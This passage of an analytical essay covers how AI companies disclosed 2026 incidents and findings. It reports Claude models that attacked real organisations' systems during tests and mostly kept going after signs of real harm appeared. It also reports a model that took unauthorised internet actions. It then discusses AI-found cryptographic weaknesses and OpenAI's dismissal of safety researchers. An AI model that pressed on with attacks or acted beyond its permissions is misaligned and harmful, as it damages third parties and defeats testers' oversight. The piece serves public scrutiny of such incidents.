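Alignment here means whether a model behaves as its developer intends. In July, Anthropic accepted Claude's written reasoning, which often described the real internet as part of the simulation, as evidence of what the model believed. In September, Anthropic acknowledged in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that Claude's statements had not been enough to support such firm conclusions about the model's beliefs.

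Two experiments on the most worrying case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, support the new explanation. In the first, researchers restarted the model partway through the test and gave it clearer signs that it was on the real internet. It acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In the second, they showed separate copies of the model the same evidence without the earlier part of the test. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system, so the evidence was clear enough for Mythos 5 to notice.

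The July post had also listed four differences between these incidents and OpenAI's, all favourable to Anthropic. Two have held up: Anthropic found the incidents through its own review, and Claude used an open connection instead of breaking out. The claim that the failure was mainly operational looks weaker. So does the claim that Anthropic's newest model had stopped once it realised its target was real, because when researchers reran that test, the model usually continued the attack. Anthropic now thinks the first result may have been luck.

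Anthropic could have avoided some of this by publishing the facts in July and leaving the cause open. Software companies often warn customers first and explain later. Even so, I would rather have a quick disclosure with a wrong explanation that the company corrects than a complete account two months later. The affected organisations needed to know immediately, and the cause mattered less to them.

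The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search, which relied on AI agents, had missed it. Staff found it in August while collecting records for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, so preparing for an outside review had already improved the disclosure. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as severe.

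Anthropic's agreement with METR gives the investigators records from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's staff share confidential information with them. The investigation was initially to last eight weeks, with an option to extend. Anthropic published the record of the Mythos 5 run for other researchers to study, but did not name the affected organisations.

Anthropic's count leaves out another incident. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. In that case the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic said it would assess the incident separately.

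The same post describes what Anthropic now requires of anyone who tests its unreleased models without the usual hacking safeguards. Testers must confirm that the environment is sealed before each evaluation, tell the model what it may and may not touch, and monitor it while it runs. Publishing these rules is useful because other companies also use outside testers and could adopt them.

The incidents also exposed a limit of system cards. Anthropic had described milder forms of both behaviours in earlier cards, but its pre-release checks had not shown that they could be this severe. The company says it is setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour after launch, with criteria for what to report and when. If the process also covers prompt injection, customers would no longer have to look in one model's card for another's new attack rates.

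In a late August report that followed its July announcement, OpenAI said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate, published a detailed report around the same time. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

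### Publishing one broken cipher and withholding others

Anthropic's models have also found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. These are harder to disclose than software bugs because no single vendor owns the mathematics, and the only complete fix may be for everyone to switch to a different method, which can take years.

On 28 July 2026, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method that was a candidate for a US standard designed to resist quantum computers. Digital signatures prove who sent a message. Claude Mythos Preview did the research in about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) said the attack significantly weakened HAWK. It also described a faster attack on a cut-down version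 of AES, a widely used cipher.

Neither finding affected a system in use, so publishing the methods put nobody at immediate risk. Publication also let other cryptographers check the work before anyone depended on HAWK.

In November Anthropic took a middle course with results about lattices, the mathematical structures behind several of the new standards. It shared the results privately with several cryptographers on 16 November and published them on 30 November. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new body that advises on how to disclose cryptographic breaks, released its assessment the same day. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), Anthropic's attack on the current standards would need far more computation than known attacks, which are themselves far from practical.

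This was close to ordinary coordinated disclosure, with two weeks of private review and an independent opinion ready at publication, but it still leaked. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) describes how a news story and the appearance of CIRG's website led people to speculate about a catastrophe before the results came out. Knodel argues that sometimes "responsible communication means waiting to communicate". That is good advice for commentators, but the rumours also show how hard it is to keep such a discovery quiet once several people know.

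In the third and more serious case, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They withheld the names of the algorithms, the methods they used and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public, did not affect the US post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice results.

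There is a strong case for withholding the methods, because attackers could use them immediately, while defenders would need months or years to replace the affected systems. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves expect to finish switching in the first half of 2027, after bringing the date forward by several years. Other well-equipped laboratories would know where to point their models from an algorithm's name alone.

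The secrecy also harms defenders less than it would with most flaws. They can still act on the statement, which supports the government's call for a faster move to the post-quantum standards. The advice would be much the same if the companies had named the algorithms.

But an organisation that can't replace everything at once would like to know which systems to replace first. It also has to trust the finders on how serious the problem is. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency has confirmed the finding is new and valid, but the US had briefed the agency privately, and independent cryptographers cannot check the work as they did in November.

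The day before the joint statement, Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, set out her view in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). She calls responsible disclosure essential when a discovery could threaten systems in use, particularly if people need time to assess it and prepare. But she distinguishes caution about publishing from slowing research. She argues that cryptography is strong because people have spent decades openly trying to break it, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in people continuing to trust cryptography.

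Anthropic and OpenAI cite Goldwasser to support continuing their research. Her argument also limits how long they can justify withholding their findings, because if others will make the same discoveries, secrecy only delays when they learn of them. That delay may be short, since the two companies found weaknesses separately within months, even if they did not find the same ones.

The companies gave no date for publishing the details. Under its policy for software flaws, Anthropic can extend deadlines when a repair is exceptionally complex, which would clearly apply here, but it also promises to explain any change. Outsiders could judge whether the delay still protects anyone if the companies set a date for reviewing the secrecy or gave an independent group such as CIRG access to the findings.

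### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Outside reviewers depend partly on what a company's staff can tell them. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI reportedly dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), OpenAI said that an investigation had found the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not give details or link the dismissals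 to METR.

The researchers give different accounts of what happened to each of them:

- **Korbak** says OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied publicly that talking to METR was his job.
- **Wang** says the stated reason was access to an executive's email. The company had granted the access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked. She says she opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.
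- **Balesni** had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking a story about OpenAI's Astra model to the press. They write that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak tried to follow the policies as they were at the time. They fear that OpenAI may use the dismissals to limit METR's access. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and the three ask the company to keep that promise.

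The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish details about former employees, and only one of the three says the company mentioned METR as the reason. Both sides' accounts of Korbak's case could be true if he shared something with METR that OpenAI considered off limits. The important question would then be whether OpenAI had told him what he could not share.

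The letter asks OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI could do that without discussing anyone's dismissal. Anthropic's agreement with METR at least states that employees may share confidential information, although it covers only one investigation. Without a similar written rule, an OpenAI employee who answers an evaluator's question has to guess whether the answer could get them fired.
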